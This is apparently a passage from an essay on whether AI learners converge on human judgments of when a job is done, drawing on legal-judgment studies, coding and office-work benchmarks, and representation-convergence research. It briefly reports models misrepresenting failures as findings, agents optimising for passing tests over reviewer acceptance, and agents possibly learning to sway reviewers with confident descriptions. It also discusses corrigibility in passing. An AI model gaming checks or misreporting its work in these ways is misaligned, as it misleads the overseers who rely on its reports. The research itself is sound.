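If several patterns fit the examples, more data will help only if it includes cases where those patterns give different answers. Simplicity rules out the grue-like patterns, provided the learner's basic vocabulary is reasonably like ours, but it isn't a reliable way to choose between rules based on hours, changes and checking time. The learner needs an unusual past case to choose between those, or someone to ask.

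If only those with human concerns can see the pattern, a preference for simplicity could lead a learner to the wrong limit. A learner that had only file counts and durations would need a long, irregular rule to describe the true limit, and would prefer a simpler rule that was wrong. A very large number of examples might correct its mistakes about ordinary jobs, but it could still misjudge a new kind of job. Data about people would help much more, because a learner that can represent a colleague's tiredness or wish for privacy may be able to describe the same limit with a short rule.

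Armstrong gives a reason for optimism. If an AI's training examples are videos of happy people, the rule that fits them best is to make more such videos. But a learner with a good model of the world could also consider that the videos show real people who are sometimes happy, an interpretation that fits far better than anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Armstrong strongly believes that the human interpretation will usually be this easy to find, but hasn't proved it.

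A learner like this doesn't have to share the concern. If it can predict what will tire or offend a colleague, it has some grasp of the concern, unlike McDowell's outsider, who can't engage with it even in imagination. McDowell might not count prediction as engagement, but convergence through people requires only accurate prediction.

Even a perfect model of the team's concerns might not give a limit for the agent, because the team may not have one yet. Armstrong describes legal equality as something people constructed from many conflicting feelings about fairness, and thinks they might construct something quite different if they started again. The team might likewise settle on a limit of 100 changes if a bad experience came up early in the discussion, and on a day's work if it didn't. The learner would then have to predict how the discussion would go, and the team's past verdicts might provide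 very little evidence of that.

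## Do language models share a standard of enough with people and with one another?

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and that text contains far more human judgments than any software team's records. If a learner can pick up people's idea of "enough" from examples, these models should have done so. To check, some researchers ask models what is reasonable and compare the answers with people's, while others give models real work and assess whether the person in charge would accept it. The models' answers seem fairly close to people's, but much of their work still falls short of what an employer or reviewer wants.

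### Simulated jurors

Asking a model to define negligence mostly tests its memory, because its training data includes the Hand formula and many court rulings. Showing it two versions of a case side by side is also unreliable, since models often detect the expected answer and give it. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, the law professor Yonathan Arbel (2025) addressed the second problem by putting each case to a fresh session with no memory of the others. A session told that 90 per cent of companies take a precaution couldn't adjust its answer to fit that of a session told that 10 per cent do. Arbel ran every experiment twice, once with the model answering in its default voice and once with it playing a character with an age, an income, a religion and a personality.

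Arbel used this method to repeat three studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts. The simulated jurors made nearly 10,000 judgments. The first study used seven models and the others used eight, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Medium.

In the first study, by Jaeger, custom strongly affected people's findings of negligence, while cost hardly did. The table shows how far each factor moved the average judgment on a 21-point scale of negligence. The effect of custom is the difference between a precaution that most others take and one that few take, and the effect of cost is the difference between a precaution that is worth its price and one that isn't.

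| | Effect of custom | Effect of cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.98 | 1.11 |
| Models playing characters | 9.71 | 4.41 |
| Models in their default voice | 8.50 | 6.75 |

When they played characters, all the models except Gemini 2.5 Pro gave custom more weight than cost. Legal textbooks put cost first and treat custom only as evidence of what is reasonable, so the models seem to have learned partly from how people talk about carelessness, not just from legal theory.

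In the second study, a customer buys something only to earn reward points and plans to give the item away. The shop assistant lies to him, either about what the item is or about the points. People think the lie about the points matters more to the customer, yet they also think he consented more fully in that version. Seven of the eight models agreed with people about which lie mattered more, and seven agreed about which version involved fuller consent. But the models rated consent much lower overall. When the lie was about the points, the average rating was 4.72 out of 7 for people and 2.42 for the models.

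In the third study, a contract's fine print allows a $2.99 fee on every payment, although the customer was told there would be no fees. All eight models rated a court as likely to enforce the fee, but they rated the customer's consent lower and the fee's fairness lowest. Ordinary people and the lawyers in the original study both ranked the three in the same order, so the ranking can't show which group the models resemble more. Five models' ratings were closer to ordinary people's and three models' were closer to the lawyers', a split that could easily be due to chance.

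### What matters and how much

Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what tends to matter to people than at estimating how much it matters. In the negligence study, custom affected people's judgments 4.5 times as much as cost did. The ratio was 2.2 for models playing characters and less than 1.3 for models in their default voice. If custom favoured a company and cost counted heavily against it, people and models could reach opposite verdicts while agreeing about which facts were relevant.

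The models also disagreed with one another, and none was closest to human judgment on every question. Mistral Medium came closest to people on negligence, with effects of 7.42 for custom and 1.69 for cost, while Grok 4 Fast came closest on consent. On the hidden fee, Mistral Medium's ratings were nearer to the lawyers'.

Arbel offers two explanations for the models' greater sensitivity to cost. The models may have learned from legal writing that cost should count, or people may care about cost too, and Jaeger's sample of 99 may have been too small to show it. A larger human study could settle this. The results without characters favour the first explanation a little, because a model that isn't imitating an ordinary person is more likely to give a textbook answer.

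The models might also have been trained on the original studies, which appeared in law reviews in 2020 and 2021. Arbel can't completely rule this out. But if a model was only repeating Jaeger's findings, its answers should not have depended on cost, and most of these models' answers did.

### Asking for a number

Researchers at Duke University tested the setting more directly by asking for amounts. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 questions to 26 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and asked each model every question 20 times. Thirteen of the questions came from Tobia's work on reasonable amounts. They also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave the reasonable amount and half the ideal. These are some of the medians for the reasonable amount:

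| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Time an employer can stop a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |

Patel and colleagues think the models did fairly well for such a vague standard, and write that no median was "wildly divergent" from the human one. That is hard to reconcile with a ninefold difference over detention. The models' answers had a reliably different distribution from people's on 23 of the 25 questions. The tests found no difference on the other two, which were about building delays and how many inappropriate comments a colleague can make before someone should report them. Many of the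 23 differences were modest. There were only four questions on which a randomly chosen model answer would be higher than a randomly chosen human answer at least 80 per cent of the time, or lower at least that often.

According to Patel and colleagues, the models may lean towards governments and companies. The models may also have been recalling laws. American immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order, which matches the models' median answer. Nearly all the models said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice, which California law normally treats as reasonable. Patel and colleagues observe that the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also argue that the answers to their questions are unlikely to appear in the training text, but that seems doubtful for these two questions.

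The models usually agreed with one another more closely than people did. For a permit to hold a demonstration in a park, the typical distance from the median answer was $75 among people and zero among models, most of which said $50. On a few questions the models were further apart than people. The typical distance for detention was 8 days among people and 60 among models, and for the error on a used car's mileage reading it was 100 miles among people and 2,000 among models.

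Patel and colleagues also compared the models with different groups of people across all 25 questions. The models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, people over 45 and graduates. The differences were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation, but they suggest that a model can match people in general and still match some groups better than others.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

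A model that can predict what a jury will call reasonable may still not stop working at a reasonable point. Software is a good place to check this, because many projects have a maintainer who decides which changes to accept. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems with automatic tests. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after a review.

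The software company Cognition has since built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks and set the conditions for accepting a solution. One condition is scope, so the grading program checks which files and how many lines the agent changed, and a language model can check whether a change stayed inside a particular function. A maintainer can make any condition a blocker, and a solution that fails a blocker scores zero.

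One task asked for a new function that prints warnings, and for its use everywhere in the project. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the maintainer had made this a blocker because the warning would be split up if someone later changed where the new function sends its text. The program's current behaviour doesn't show that the change is incomplete, so the agent would have to consider how other programmers might later change the code.

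Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) puts more emphasis on thoroughness. If the user reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, a thorough agent fixes both. In the earlier example of the failing test, suppose a second function in the date module, which counts the days until a payment is due, also returns one day too few. A thorough agent should fix that function too, even though the user mentioned only one test, but it still shouldn't rename variables throughout the file. Both changes go beyond the literal request, and the extra fix might change more lines than the renaming, so the agent has to work out which one the user would want.

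The models differ much more on the new version than on the previous one:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 (%) | Fall in points | Score on version 1.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 9.1 | 54.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 10.5 | 53.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 19.0 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 21.2 | 47.5 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 | 47.0 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9 | 26.1 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3 | 24.6 | 43.9 |
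| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 26.5 | 44.2 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from about 11 points to about 28. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1 per cent for a newer model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Thoroughness may explain part of the wider gap, but the new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 67 per cent more files on average. The scores also don't distinguish doing too much from doing too little, since an agent can get zero for editing a file it should have left alone or for missing the second bug.

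The benchmark's standard is also stricter than ordinary practice. In 80 per cent of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and Cognition explains that its reviewers often found subtle problems in the accepted versions. In Tobia's terms, the standard has moved from the average towards the ideal. A model that failed a task might still have written a change a busy maintainer would have accepted.

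### Too much on the chart, too little in the experiment

Office work shows both kinds of error more clearly. The research group Epoch AI gave models some of its regular tasks and graded them as it would grade its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65 per cent of the requirements. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic, it included so much information that the result was hard to read, although it had many examples of Epoch's style. A human designer produced a simple chart. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

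One model included too much, and the other stopped before checking whether its experiment had worked. These are single examples and don't show that either developer's models generally err in that direction. Hong and colleagues found that models performed better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

A second round in November tested newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts, whereas an experienced researcher would usually use a first attempt to find out what is wrong with the plan.

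Paying clients are another source of standards. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a freelance project at least as well as a paid professional did. When the index first appeared, the best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 for GPT-5.5. According to a reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues, 45.6 per cent of failures on the index involved work below a professional standard, and 35.7 per cent involved incomplete or malformed files. The second group probably contains many cases of stopping too early, but it also includes broken files.

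### Agreement from a shared source

Agreement among the 26 models in the Duke study is weaker evidence that there is a good reason for their answer than agreement among 26 people who had never met, because developers trained the models on much of the same text. Suppose a learner with no good reason to choose 24 hours' notice would still choose it one time in five because it is a round number. The chance that 26 independent learners would all choose it is less than one in a billion billion. If they had all copied the answer from one source, the chance would be one in five.

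Real models fall between these extremes. Patel and colleagues note that many developers train their models on overlapping collections of web pages, use similar network designs, and then adjust the models with similar methods. They cite earlier research in which different models gave strikingly similar answers even to open-ended questions. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that the world leads learners to a particular idea of enough.

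Agreement between models and people isn't independent either, since people wrote the text the models learned from. At most, it supports the idea that models converge on a standard by learning it from people. Arbel's models reproduced a preference for custom that legal textbooks reject, which suggests that a learner can pick up some of the inputs to human judgment without anyone stating them as a rule. But none of these experiments can show that a learner would find those inputs without human data. The foraging agents described earlier had no human examples to copy, but they learned only when to leave a patch.

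Disagreement between models is more informative. If human writing determined how much weight each factor deserves, models trained on much of the same writing should have similar weights. Arbel found large differences in those weights, and the Duke team found that models gave widely varying answers about how long a government may detain someone. Either the shared text doesn't determine the weights, or something developers do later changes them.

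### Knowing what is enough and doing it

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by rewarding some responses over others. An agent rewarded mainly for passing tests could hand in work that no reviewer would like, even if it knew what reviewers wanted, just as a programmer paid for each passing test might. Its behavior would then show what its training rewarded, and might reveal little about its concept of a finished job.

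Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 more of this training, so the two models offer a rough comparison. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the score on FrontierCode 1.1 rose from 44.2 to 50.0 per cent. On version 2.0, SWE-2 leads Kimi K3 by 6.2 points. But it also gained 5.8 points on Terminal-Bench 4, where the instructions specify almost everything. Most of the improvement could therefore come from better programming, with little change in how well the model infers what a maintainer wants.

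The amount of work a model does also depends on its reasoning effort setting, which controls how much it thinks before answering. Cognition trained SWE-2 at all its effort levels in a single run, so the same network can stop early or late depending on the level. FrontierCode reports each model's score at the effort level where it performs best. Stopping early at a low setting doesn't show what the model's standard of enough is.

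Developers also change how their models handle unclear requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as better than its predecessors at deciding when to fill a gap in the instructions, when to ask, and when to wait for an answer. Earlier models sometimes mistook a correction for a new goal and lost track of the original limits. OpenAI is describing its own product, and even if the description is accurate, the newer model might have a better concept of scope or might only have had more practice at asking. Arbel similarly suggests that the low consent ratings could come from safety training. Comparing models before and after that training would help test this.

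For agents, a useful experiment would have a model predict whether a maintainer will accept its change, then compare the prediction with the maintainer's verdict and with what the model does. If the model correctly predicts a rejection and submits the change anyway, its estimate of the limit is accurate and something else explains the submission. If it confidently predicts approval for a change the maintainer rejects, its estimate is probably wrong. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which points towards the second explanation, although a bias towards their own style acquired in training would produce the same result.

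## Does a better model of the world lead to the human version?

An agent that wrongly expects a maintainer to approve its work has a gap in its world model, its internal account of how its surroundings work. The gap might close as the agent learns more about code, projects and people, and its idea of "enough" might then move towards ours. In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth debated the more general question of how many human concepts an AI would share once it understood the world very well.

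### Electrons, actions and ease

Yudkowsky thinks an AI would probably share many of the human concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised if it had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts about what an agent can do with things, and the least in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the mind using them works.

His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". He writes that easiness "isn't in the environment". An AI with no notion of effort might sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them, or only by whether it can predict them. He adds that "easy to understand" may be general enough for such an AI to develop some matching concept anyway. This view is milder than his 2022 one, when he called the thinking of such systems "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

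The failing test involves concepts of all three kinds. Any good programmer, human or not, could discover that the function returns one day too few. Renaming a variable throughout the project might take an afternoon by hand or a second with a script, so whether it is a small job depends on what the programmer can do. Whether the code is clear enough to leave alone depends on what the reader finds easy. If Yudkowsky is right, learners should agree most about whether the test passes and least about whether the file is readable enough.

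It isn't always obvious which concepts are reflective. One list in the discussion includes "appealing" as a reflective concept and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective ones. A commenter disagreed with the classification of "marriage". After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say two people were never married, while a neighbour would say they were. The priest and the neighbour can agree about every ceremony and document and still give different weight to church and state. The cautious and tidy teams are in much the same position. Their members have the same kind of mind, so a limit can vary from group to group even if nothing about it is reflective.

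### Easy for whom?

Wentworth replied about a year and a half later, agreeing that an AI won't use "easy to understand" the way people do. But "easy for a human to understand" is a different concept, because it describes humans, who are part of a nonhuman learner's environment. Wentworth thinks it may be a natural abstraction for any mind that has to predict people, though he isn't confident of this. Another commenter points out that we could probably learn what an intelligent alien species finds easy without consulting our own sense of ease.

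Suppose a user asks an agent to make the date function readable enough for a new colleague. The agent might have two measures of readability, one for itself and one for the colleague. Its own hardly varies, because it reads a 400-line function about as easily as a ten-line one, while the colleague's gets worse with every nested condition and abbreviated name. The user means the colleague's measure, but an agent that had both could still go wrong by using its own.

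Wentworth therefore warns against assuming that an AI will use a reflective concept as we do, even when it has the human version. One commenter compares such a system to an actor who can play a killer convincingly without ever feeling the urge to kill. Neither Wentworth nor Yudkowsky gives a reason to think that a learner would arrive at the colleague's measure without modelling people, so modelling people is the only likely route to it that their exchange supports.

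They also disagree about corrigibility, or openness to correction. Yudkowsky regards it as heavily reflective. He identifies it by asking how an AI that knows it makes mistakes would want a second AI to behave if it imagined building one. Wentworth answers that a reflective question can pick out behaviour that isn't reflective. For example, the first AI might want the second to have a working off-switch, which we can describe without mentioning anyone's inner workings. He thinks the earlier argument about the cook and the shared kitchen may describe much of that behaviour directly.

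Part of scope may be like this too. The question "What would I want an assistant to leave alone if it might have misunderstood me?" is reflective, but one sensible answer, "anything that has no backup", refers only to files and their copies.

### Predicting a world full of people

Another participant in the exchange gave a more general reason to expect human values in a good world model. Our values depend on what goes on inside us, but so does the behaviour of everything we strongly affect, such as traffic, prices and software projects. Predicting people takes little computation if they are treated as if they pursue goals, so an efficient world model should contain those goals as fairly explicit variables. For example, an agent predicting whether a change will be merged into the project by Friday needs to know how much change the reviewer will accept.

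A critic replied that what people pursue is often very different from what they say they value. The answer was that a good predictor would represent both, since people's beliefs about their values also affect what they do. Knowing what people are trying and failing to express would help too, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes.

This reply saves the argument but complicates its conclusion. Suppose a reviewer tells everyone to keep changes under 100 lines, lets 300 lines through when tired, and on reflection would rather have judged each change by its risk. A very good model of the reviewer contains all three limits. The second is the most useful for predicting a decision on Friday, when the reviewer is tired. But nothing in the model marks any of the three as what the user meant by "enough", and improving its predictions doesn't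 change that.

Another commenter argued that a system sharing none of our concepts couldn't use our science either. It wouldn't understand any of our books, including those about electrons, so it would have to repeat centuries of experiments. A system that can learn physics from human writing can probably also learn what the writers cared about.

In an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that because AI systems learn from human text first, they need to grasp ideas like helpfulness and honesty very early. Researchers who look inside trained networks often find concepts that people recognise, though Carlsmith grants that this evidence is selective. He also distinguishes having a concept from being motivated by it, and thinks it quite plausible that AI systems have strange motives.

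Carlsmith adds that a program can sort pictures of cats well enough for practical use without matching human judgment on every picture, and that people wouldn't agree about every picture anyway. The same could be true of an agent's idea of scope.

### Measuring whether two networks agree

Yudkowsky and Wentworth both start from the idea that capable learners will share at least some concepts of the natural world. The best-known evidence for this concerns the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They hypothesized that as neural networks become more capable, their representations (the lists of numbers they produce internally for a given input) become more alike, because the networks all approach the same statistical model of the reality behind their data.

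Two networks can use completely different numbers for the same picture, so researchers compare relations between items. In the main test, a vision model receives 1,024 pictures and a language model receives their captions. For each item i, researchers find its k nearest neighbours in each model, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and calculate the average share they have in common:

overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

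With k = 10, unrelated models would have an overlap of about 10/1,023, or 1 per cent. A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items, including distant ones. It equals 1 when the patterns of similarities match, apart from overall scale.

The two measures can give different results. Suppose one model places a cat 1 unit from a dog and 10 units from a car, and another places it 1 unit from the dog and 2 from the car. The dog is the cat's nearest neighbour in both models, but the distance from the cat to the car differs. Huh and colleagues reported that agreement between models increased with capability on both measures.

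### How much of the agreement is chance?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger models can look more alike by chance. Wider models represent each item with more numbers, and when there are many numbers and few items, even unrelated tables of data appear related. Deeper models have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, any of which could match well by chance.

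Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and to repeat the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They take the score τ that shuffled data exceed only about 5 per cent of the time and treat it as the new zero:

calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

If the observed score is below τ, the calibrated score is zero. In an invented example, two small models score 0.40 with a τ of 0.30, which gives a calibrated score of 0.14. Two larger models score 0.50 with a τ of 0.45, which gives 0.09. The larger models therefore appear to agree more than the small ones by raw score, but less after calibration.

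Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that more capable models increasingly place the same items near each other, but that there is little evidence that the models' overall layouts match.

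In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in October that the calibration itself may have removed the trend. The CKA that chance produces varies from layer to layer, and τ follows the layer where it is highest, even if the best real match is in another layer. In some model families, this chance level rises with model size at least as fast as the score does. The next table gives the trend in each family, from 1 if larger language models always score higher to −1 if they always score lower.

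| Language-model family | CKA trend before calibration | CKA trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead compared the models at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open". That seems right, especially since two of the families had only three sizes each, which is too few for a reliable trend.

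Their other results also make the agreement about neighbours look less secure. The original study clipped extreme values before rescaling the data. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping, the trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap reversed for BLOOMZ at middle depth, to −1.00 and −0.92. The overlap is also small. Vision and language models typically shared 9.1 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours with 256 pictures and 0.85 per cent with 16,384, compared with about 3.9 and 0.06 per cent by chance. Part of the fall occurs because, with more pictures, the ten nearest are much more alike and harder to tell apart. But most of the closest neighbours still differ between models that are supposed to be converging.

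### Agreement about order, disagreement about distance

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the important difference is between relations and distances, and has little to do with near and far. The researchers linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible set of connections, then counted the connections that two models shared. More capable models shared more connections, even after calibration. But when the lengths of the connections also had to match, agreement fell and the trend flattened. Shi and colleagues question how global the first result is, because about 88 per cent of the shared connections join an item to its nearest neighbour.

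There is a mathematical reason why learners might agree about order and not about distance. Shi and colleagues prove that in one idealised setting, two learners with different training objectives end up with the same ordering of distances, but where one has the squared distance D, the other has

2 × (1 − e^(−D/2t))

with t a fixed setting of the training. If t is 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The second is still larger, but it is no longer twice the first. More data would never remove this difference, because the two objectives define different right answers. In real vision and language models, however, stretching of this kind explained very little of the disagreement, so their differences are less orderly than in the idealised case.

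If concepts of sufficiency behaved the same way, better learners might agree about which requests are alike and which responses are larger, but not about how large is too large. People show this pattern with crimes, ranking offences similarly but choosing very different sentences. A limit needs something like a distance, because it marks a point on a scale. Even robust agreement about which requests are alike would therefore be better evidence that learners share the inputs to a judgement of "enough" than that they set the limit in the same place.

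### Learning the same physics

Most of these networks learned from pictures or text, and nobody trained them specifically to predict what happens next. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether better world models converge in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. They trained networks to predict the effects of actions in five simulated environments, including a maze, a rope and a pile of grains. The networks all used the same predictor design, but each saw the scene through a different ready-made vision system, which stayed fixed.

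At the start of training, the predicting parts were usually less alike than the vision systems that fed them. They became more alike over ten rounds of training, particularly when the vision systems were transformers. In several cases, the researchers could join layers from two different networks with a small adapter, and the combined network still planned well. This is good evidence that a shared prediction task can make learners more alike, beyond any similarity that comes from their inputs.

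The exception, a network whose vision system used an older design called a ResNet, stayed far from the others. It was also the worst planner in four of the five environments and tied with none in the fifth. Perhaps it hadn't learned the physics well enough to converge, but Li and colleagues attribute the difference to its design and note that similarity and planning skill didn't always go together. Similarity also stopped rising steadily later in training. The environments contained ropes and blocks but no people, so any convergence involved the kind of concept on which Yudkowsky and Wentworth already expect agreement.

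### The same question, different reasoning

Learners that describe a situation the same way may still make different decisions about it. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models, a measure of how similar their internal representations are, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

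The models also resembled each other more on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work similarly, while questions about everyday life can be answered well in many ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it would need a separate test.

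If they are right, learners should converge best on limits that can be calculated, such as how long a plank must be to cross a ditch. Whether a kitchen floor is clean enough would be more like the everyday problems, with several workable ways to decide. Two models could then represent the floor, the mop and the request almost identically but stop mopping at different times. Arbel's simulated jurors were similar in one respect, since most of the models responded to the same facts but weighted them differently.

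There are reasons for caution about the numbers. Usama and Chang used raw CKA scores, which Gröger and colleagues had shown to depend on width. Untrained networks were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), and neighbour overlap confirmed that result, so a high score can reflect a shared design without any knowledge of the world. The models also date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than the best current ones. Stronger systems might have more reasoning in common.

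Even if the internal states of two networks matched perfectly, it would still be unclear what those states represented. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state occurs when its owner sees either a dog or a horse in bad light, it's unclear why the state should mean "dog" and not "dog, or horse in bad light", since correlation fits both meanings. Landau and Keren favour theories on which the meaning depends partly on what the rest of the system uses the state for.

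An internal variable that rises as an agent finishes a job would raise the same problem. It might track whether the work serves its purpose, whether the tests pass, or whether the agent's instructions have run out. These would go together in nearly every routine job, so two agents could have matching variables without either having our concept. Researchers would have to change the variable and see what the agent did. Usama and Chang tried something like this. They found information in the models about whether an answer was correct, and it partly carried over from one model to another. But removing it changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of the answers.

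### Do better networks see as we do?

Networks could become more like one another without becoming more like people. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared vision networks with recordings from neurons that help monkeys recognise objects. The match improved with performance until the networks identified about 70 per cent of the pictures in a standard test, and then it got worse. One network from 2023 that was better than people at the task matched the neurons no better than a small one from 2019.

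The networks seem to have found clues that people don't use. Linsley and colleagues asked people to highlight the parts of a picture that showed what it was, and compared these with the parts that most affected each network's answer. A moderately accurate network matched people best. More accurate ones relied more on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the parts that people had highlighted, the networks also matched the monkeys' neurons better.

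A coding agent could follow a similar path. At first, learning what makes work acceptable would bring it closer to the reviewers' judgment. Later it might learn that reviewers approve more changes on Fridays, or that a confident description helps. Those clues would improve its predictions but have nothing to do with whether the work was sufficient. Linsley and colleagues' last result suggests that training the agent on reviewers' reasons as well as their verdicts could help.

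The decline may not hold for every kind of network or every measure. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2, a recent family of models, had the best overall match with the human visual cortex. But very different models had comparable scores, and on one measure the best of them matched a person's brain at least as well as another person's brain did. That measure therefore can't capture everything that makes human vision distinctive.

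The evidence from language is also mixed. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that used brain scans. Most of them fit a simple formula to predict a person's brain activity from a model's internal numbers when both received the same words or pictures. Larger models mostly gave better predictions. But larger models also give the formula more numbers to use, and when one team controlled for this, the advantage shrank or reversed. Another team found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions.

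López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies generally support the Platonic hypothesis, though they admit that not all the evidence is positive. The result for 100 million words doesn't fit that conclusion well. If better prediction brought models closer to people, the billions of extra words should have helped more.

### What a reader finds hard

Reading times are the closest thing in this research to Yudkowsky's "easy to understand", because people linger on words that give them trouble. Researchers compare those times with a model's surprisal for each word:

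surprisal = −log2 P(word, given the words before it)

Surprisal measures how unlikely a word was according to a language model's predictions. A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/4,096 has 12. For some years, better language models gave surprisals that fit human reading times better. Then the relationship reversed, and larger models began to fit reading times worse.

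One explanation, described in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of reading in Chinese, is that large models predict rare words too well. In a passage about medieval navigation, a large model might give "astrolabe" a surprisal of only 4 bits, while most readers would still slow down. The study also mentions that larger models tend to underestimate the time people spend on names and overestimate the time they spend on short grammatical words. Surprisal from larger models also predicts brain scans less well, according to *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025).

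Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* that reading speed depends mostly on simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the previous word. They used eye-tracking records from 470 people who read 55 short passages. Counts of single words and word pairs fit the reading times better than counts of longer sequences. In one family of language models, the fit was best after about 2 billion of the 300 billion words and word fragments used in training, which was also about when the models' predictions most resembled the simple counts.

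Michaelov and Levy think the reason is timing. A reader usually spends less than a quarter of a second on a word, and the eye has to prepare its next movement before the brain has fully worked out the sentence. They don't claim that people understand language through word counts. Better models do predict some other signs of human processing more accurately, including a brain response that begins about 0.3 seconds after a word appears.

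These results support Yudkowsky on one point. A model's own sense of what is easy to read can drift away from ours as the model improves, so an agent that judged readability by its own surprisal might get worse at writing for people. The results don't count against Wentworth, because he expects the human version to appear in a model of people, and surprisal isn't one. To test his claim, researchers would have to ask language models to predict how long a reader will spend on each word, and see whether larger models do better. A large model might correctly predict that "astrolabe" slows people down, even if it had given the word a high probability.

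### Nobody has compared limits this way

These comparisons used photographs, captions, stories, exam-style problems and simulated objects. None tested whether networks agree about when a job is finished or how much is too much. The closest is a study covered in the review by López-Cardona and colleagues, which used brain scans of people making moral judgments. Extra training on moral reasoning didn't consistently bring language models closer to those scans. But the study measured resemblance to brain activity, and a model could share a person's standard of right and wrong without resembling their brain activity, or the reverse.

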